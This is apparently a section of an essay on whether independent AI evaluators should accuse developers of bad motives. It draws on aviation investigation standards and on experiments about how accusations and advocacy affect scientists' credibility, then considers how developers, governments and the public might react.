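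Air-accident investigators go further and leave blame out of their work. ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, sets the international standard for these investigations in *Annex 13* (2024). Under that standard, the sole objective of a safety investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts and other bodies can still assign blame, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires them to do so in separate proceedings.

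An investigator can still report that a mechanic skipped an inspection and that the airline's schedule left no time for it. The investigator leaves others to decide whether the mechanic or the airline deserves punishment. Similarly, an AI evaluator could report that a company switched off its monitors and recommend a way to prevent it from happening again.

Leaving blame to others works less well when somebody may have caused a crash deliberately. After accidents linked to suspected unlawful interference, people questioned whether safety investigations could proceed independently or be completed. Some investigations had ended early or passed to other organisations, and their final reports came late or never appeared. In March 2026, ICAO responded with new guidance under which a country with a conflict of interest may hand the investigation to another country or invite outside observers. ICAO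 also clarified that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay. The changes apply from 23 November 2028.

AI evaluators could easily copy the investigators' restraint, but they have no right to evidence, and there is often no separate body to decide who was at fault. If METR finds a serious gap in monitoring and leaves the question of intent to others, it may never be examined. An evaluator in that position could at least ask the company to preserve its records so that a court or regulator could examine them later.

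### Experiments on accusations and advocacy

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI evaluators lose credibility by judging developers' motives. The closest evidence is about scientists and bears on somewhat different questions.

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, tested how accusations against a scientist affect belief in the scientist's claim. They gave questionnaires to 439 American college students and then to 199 adults from an online panel. Participants read short scientific claims, for example that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some claims appeared alone, while others came with a criticism of the research or the researcher.

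Participants then rated their attitude to the truth of the claim on a six-point scale. The table shows how much each criticism changed the average rating, compared with the same claim on its own. A negative number means participants found the claim less convincing.

| Criticism | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this study | −0.70 | −0.67 |
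| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier study | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

The four larger effects did not differ reliably from one another, and the two smaller ones did not differ reliably from zero. Telling people that the scientist had consulted for the powder's maker reduced their belief about as much as telling them that his study had no control group. The missing control group is a better reason for doubt, because a study without one can hardly support the claim, while a consultant can still run a good study.

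An evaluator that questions a developer's motives might therefore weaken belief in a true safety claim. It might also gain little by adding an accusation to a flaw it has already demonstrated, since the charge of fabricating data in the same study had no reliably greater effect than the flaw alone. Barnes and colleagues suggest that a second criticism can do little further damage once the first has destroyed people's trust.

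The experiment did not measure how making an accusation affects the accuser's credibility. The questionnaire presented each criticism as fact, and in the fabrication cases attributed it to an official ethics investigation. No one defended the scientist, and participants had no reason to ask what the critic stood to gain. A real evaluator would face a denial within hours and questions about its own funding soon after.

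An experiment by John Kotcher and colleagues, published in 2017, measured a speaker's credibility, but the speaker was recommending policies, not accusing anyone. The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* reports that in the summer of 2014, the team showed American adults a short biography of Dave Wilson, a fictional climate scientist, and one of his Facebook posts. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* describes the 1,235 participants as nationally representative.

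Each participant saw one of six versions of the post. In the mildest, Wilson discussed recent evidence on climate change. In others, he described the risks and benefits of several policies, called for action in general, or supported a particular policy. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants, not when he argued for cutting emissions from coal-fired ones.

Climate Access' *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists* reports that participants thought some of the scientist's stronger statements were more influenced by his personal politics and more intended to persuade. But this did not generally make them trust him less.

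The result is limited because participants read only one post, without seeing the interview it promoted, and the team did not test openly partisan statements. Conservatives also found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to treat them as a "green light" to say anything without considering the consequences, according to the publisher's announcement, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

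Later research on protests is mixed. In a survey before and after the 2017 March for Science, liberals' attitudes to scientists improved and conservatives' worsened, according to *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*. *Out of the labs and into the streets* reports a large American experiment in which scientists' involvement in a climate protest had no effect on any outcome. However, only 29.2% of participants in the relevant groups mentioned a scientist's involvement when describing the article they had read, so some of the others may have missed it.

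These studies are some evidence that an evaluator could support a law on outside access without losing much public trust. They are much less useful for predicting what would happen if it accused a named company of concealment, because that is a factual claim the company may be able to disprove, while a call for a law is a view about what people should do.

Researchers could test this directly by showing three groups the same evaluation report with one sentence changed. One group would read that the company removed a figure, another that its reason for removing the figure was inadequate, and the third that it meant to hide a risk. The researchers would then ask each group how much it trusted the evaluator, the company and the technical finding. They could ask again after showing each group the company's denial, since an accusation may persuade people at first but later make them trust the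 evaluator less.

### How each audience might react

The four main audiences differ in what they know and want, so one average result would not settle the matter for all of them.

A developer knows its own reasons much better than an evaluator does, so if the evaluator wrongly accuses it of bad motives, the company's staff will see the mistake immediately and may trust the evaluator's technical work less. Engineers who agreed that monitoring was inadequate would also find it harder to press for improvements, because colleagues might think they were siding with an accuser. Specialists may respond better to criticism of methods than to criticism of motives. Barnes and colleagues cite earlier research in which scientists considered a researcher's methods much more important to credibility than the source of funding.

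If an evaluator accused a developer of bad motives, rival developers could quote the accusation to customers and politicians. This would be a particular problem for METR because it has far wider access at Anthropic than at OpenAI. It could check an innocent explanation from Anthropic more easily, so it might judge OpenAI more harshly even if both had behaved alike. People who already think METR is too close to Anthropic would see favouritism. Rivals might also worry about being accused next and ask for tighter contracts. Publishing the same kind of redaction count for every company would reduce both problems, provided that METR also explained the differences in access.

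Governments are better placed than evaluators to establish intent, because some agencies can demand internal messages and question people under oath. They mainly need an evaluator to give a reliable account of what happened and say where the relevant records are. An unsupported accusation could make a careful official doubt that account, or give a pretext to an official who already wanted to punish the company.

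An evaluator may also become a witness. In the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, for example, METR could describe its communications with him to a court or regulator, if its agreements or the law allowed it to. It would be a less convincing witness if it had already said why OpenAI dismissed him.

The public is fairly supportive of outside evaluation. Brundage and colleagues cite polling in which Americans preferred assessments of AI systems by independent experts to companies' assessments of their own systems, and even to direct testing by government. They also cite research across several industries in which auditing made organisations' claims more credible. An evaluator that made careless accusations would risk losing that goodwill for itself and for other evaluators, since few people could tell them apart.

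Members of the public can also draw their own conclusions if an evaluator clearly describes the conditions it worked under. One reader of METR's Hugging Face report, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, criticised only OpenAI. The reader objected that the company had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation, and wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. METR had published the terms without making any such accusation, and the reader did not lose trust in METR.
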